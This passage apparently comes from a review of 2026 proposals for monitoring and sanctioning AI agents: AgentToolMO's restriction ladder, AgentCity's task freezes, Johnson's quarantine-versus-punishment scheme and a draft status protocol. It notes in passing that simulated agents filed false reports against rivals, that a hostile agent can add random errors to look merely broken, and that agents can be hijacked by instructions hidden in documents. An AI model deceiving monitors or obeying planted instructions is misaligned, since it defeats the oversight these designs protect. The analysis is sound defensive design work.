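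That shortcut can restrict many tools by mistake at once. Sharma and colleagues suggest raising the restriction threshold from 50 to 70 for safety-critical services. If an operator applied this setting to the wrong group, every Monitored tool with a score between 50 and 70 would lose write access immediately. Putting the old threshold back would not restore them, because a Restricted tool needs a score of at least 70 to recover. The design has no cap on how many tools one policy change can restrict.

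### The way back up

The paper calls false restrictions "self-correcting" and says that a tool resumes full operation after its next clean evaluation. But its table of transitions requires an operator's approval before a Restricted tool can move up. An operator can authorise automatic recovery in advance, but the paper describes this only for re-evaluations after a policy change. Otherwise, a healthy tool stays restricted until an operator approves the move. It then spends at least 14 days in Monitored, with its write access restored, before it is Trusted again.

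A wrong revocation does more lasting harm, because AgentToolMO counts revocations over a tool's whole life and has no way to remove one. If the system wrongly revokes a tool twice and then, years later, revokes it for a real fault, the observation period will be 28 days instead of seven. Unlike the penalties for anomalies, the count never decays, so one wrong revocation a year would bring even a healthy tool to the 56-day maximum in its fourth year.

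The simulation could not have revealed any of this because each run lasted only three days, shorter than even the shortest observation period and the 14 clean days needed for full recovery. The researchers also built a working prototype and confirmed that it moves tools between states as intended, but did not test it on a live network. They acknowledge that a company could exaggerate faults in a rival's tools, much as some simulated agents filed false reports against competitors.

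### AgentCity: stop first, then ask

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reverses the order of AgentToolMO's ladder. It proposes an economy in which AI agents with different owners bid for tasks under rules stored on a blockchain. A monitor uses two separate scoring systems to compare each agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If it finds an anomaly, it freezes the task at once, and people decide whether the task may continue.

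An immediate freeze gives a compromised agent no grace period. It is also fairly narrow, since it stops only one of the agent's tasks. However, any later task that needs the frozen task's result also has to wait, so a false alarm early in a large project could hold up most of the work.

A human review panel can also impose a much wider sanction by freezing every agent that belongs to one owner. The panel needs at least five members to decide, which makes it harder for one person to abuse the power but can also make mistakes slow to clear. If a bug froze 100 tasks and five people had to look at each one, clearing them would take 500 reviews.

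AgentCity, unlike AgentToolMO, removes a freeze from the count if people judge that it was a false alarm, and the agent's reputation doesn't suffer. This works only if they decide quickly enough, because a bug that froze many tasks within a few minutes could trigger an Emergency Stop before anyone had reviewed the first freeze.

There are no results yet on how well this works. Ruan and Zhang have published detailed predictions for simulations with 50 to 1,000 agents, but the experiments were still in progress when their paper appeared.

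### Broken agents and hostile ones

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) considers a shared knowledge base in which AI agents submit, review and dispute articles. An agent that submits the same article ten times may have a bug, or it may be trying to overwhelm reviewers, and the paper proposes a different response to each case.

A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its submissions move to a low-priority queue. Nothing goes on its disciplinary record, and it can return to full participation once someone repairs it. A hostile agent faces a ladder of penalties, from warnings through rate limits and suspension to a ban, and each violation brings the next step closer.

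The system distinguishes malfunctions from attacks by the pattern of errors. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while errors that depend on the quality of the article, such as consistently rejecting good ones, suggest an attack. The test will sometimes fail, because a bug can produce regular errors and a hostile agent can add random mistakes to look broken. An agent can also do harm that looks deliberate because someone has hijacked it with instructions hidden in a document, even though its owner has done nothing wrong.

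Misclassification does limited damage at first, because quarantine reduces a hostile agent's influence too. The bigger risk is the time limit on quarantine, after which an unrepaired agent moves to the punishment ladder. Johnson argues that without the limit, permanently broken agents would waste reviewers' time, but the limit also punishes agents for slow repairs. The system could instead keep such an agent in quarantine and stop reviewing its submissions until its owner reports a fix.

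Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types, including honest, broken and malicious ones, over 500 rounds. No agent reached the first level of sanctions in any of the 30 runs of each scenario, and switching sanctions off did not change the results. The paper nevertheless reports that the system wrongly sanctioned 3.3% of honest and broken agents in the milder scenario. It reports the same figure with sanctions switched off, so the figure cannot measure real sanctions.

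One possible reason sanctions were unnecessary in the simulation is that agents with poor records had less influence on votes, which may have contained them before they broke enough rules to be sanctioned. When Johnson removed that weighting, the share of accepted articles that were good fell from 82.6% to 79.4% in the milder scenario and from 80.7% to 73.8% in the more hostile one.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, proposes a shared way to describe an agent's condition so that other systems can tell faults from suspicion. It records an agent's health and its disciplinary status separately, so "degraded" doesn't imply "quarantined". A safety system or an operator can set the quarantine status even if the agent reports that it is fine, and the record shows who set it. Other agents can then send their work elsewhere.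 They would also do this after a mistaken quarantine, so whoever lifts it has to update the shared status promptly.

### Deterring an agent that forgets

Many AI agents keep no memory between tasks, so, as Johnson points out, an agent may not know in one round that the system sanctioned it in the last. A warning, the lowest step on Johnson's ladder, works only by discouraging the next offence, so it has no effect on such an agent. Rate limits and suspensions still work because the system enforces them whether or not the agent remembers.

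Johnson's design lets agents look up their own status and holds them responsible for doing so. An agent without memory will check only if its developer has built in that step. Showing the agent its record at the start of each task would be more reliable. Whether this would change the agent's behaviour is unknown, since neither Johnson's simulation nor Ericsson's used real language models.

Deterrence can still work on the people behind an agent. Johnson notifies the agent's operator when sanctions become serious, and Ruan and Zhang go further by putting the owner's stake at risk. For this to discourage cheating, the expected loss has to exceed the expected gain:

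stake × share forfeited × chance of detection > gain from cheating

In their prototype the stake is 150 units, a sanctioned owner forfeits a third of it, and the chance of detection is about 80%. The expected loss is about 40 units, or ten cents, which would deter almost nobody. They calculate that a task from which a cheat could gain $100,000 would need a stake of about $376,000. At the same rate of forfeiture, a wrongful sanction would cost an honest owner about $124,000. Stakes that large would also shut out most small developers.

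A company can respond to AgentToolMO's lengthening observation periods by testing its tools more carefully, although the tools themselves don't learn from them. Longer periods are also useful even if no one remembers the earlier ones, because a tool that fails again after a repair probably wasn't fixed, and the next repair should be tested for longer. A mistaken revocation isn't evidence of a failed repair, so it should not lengthen the next period.
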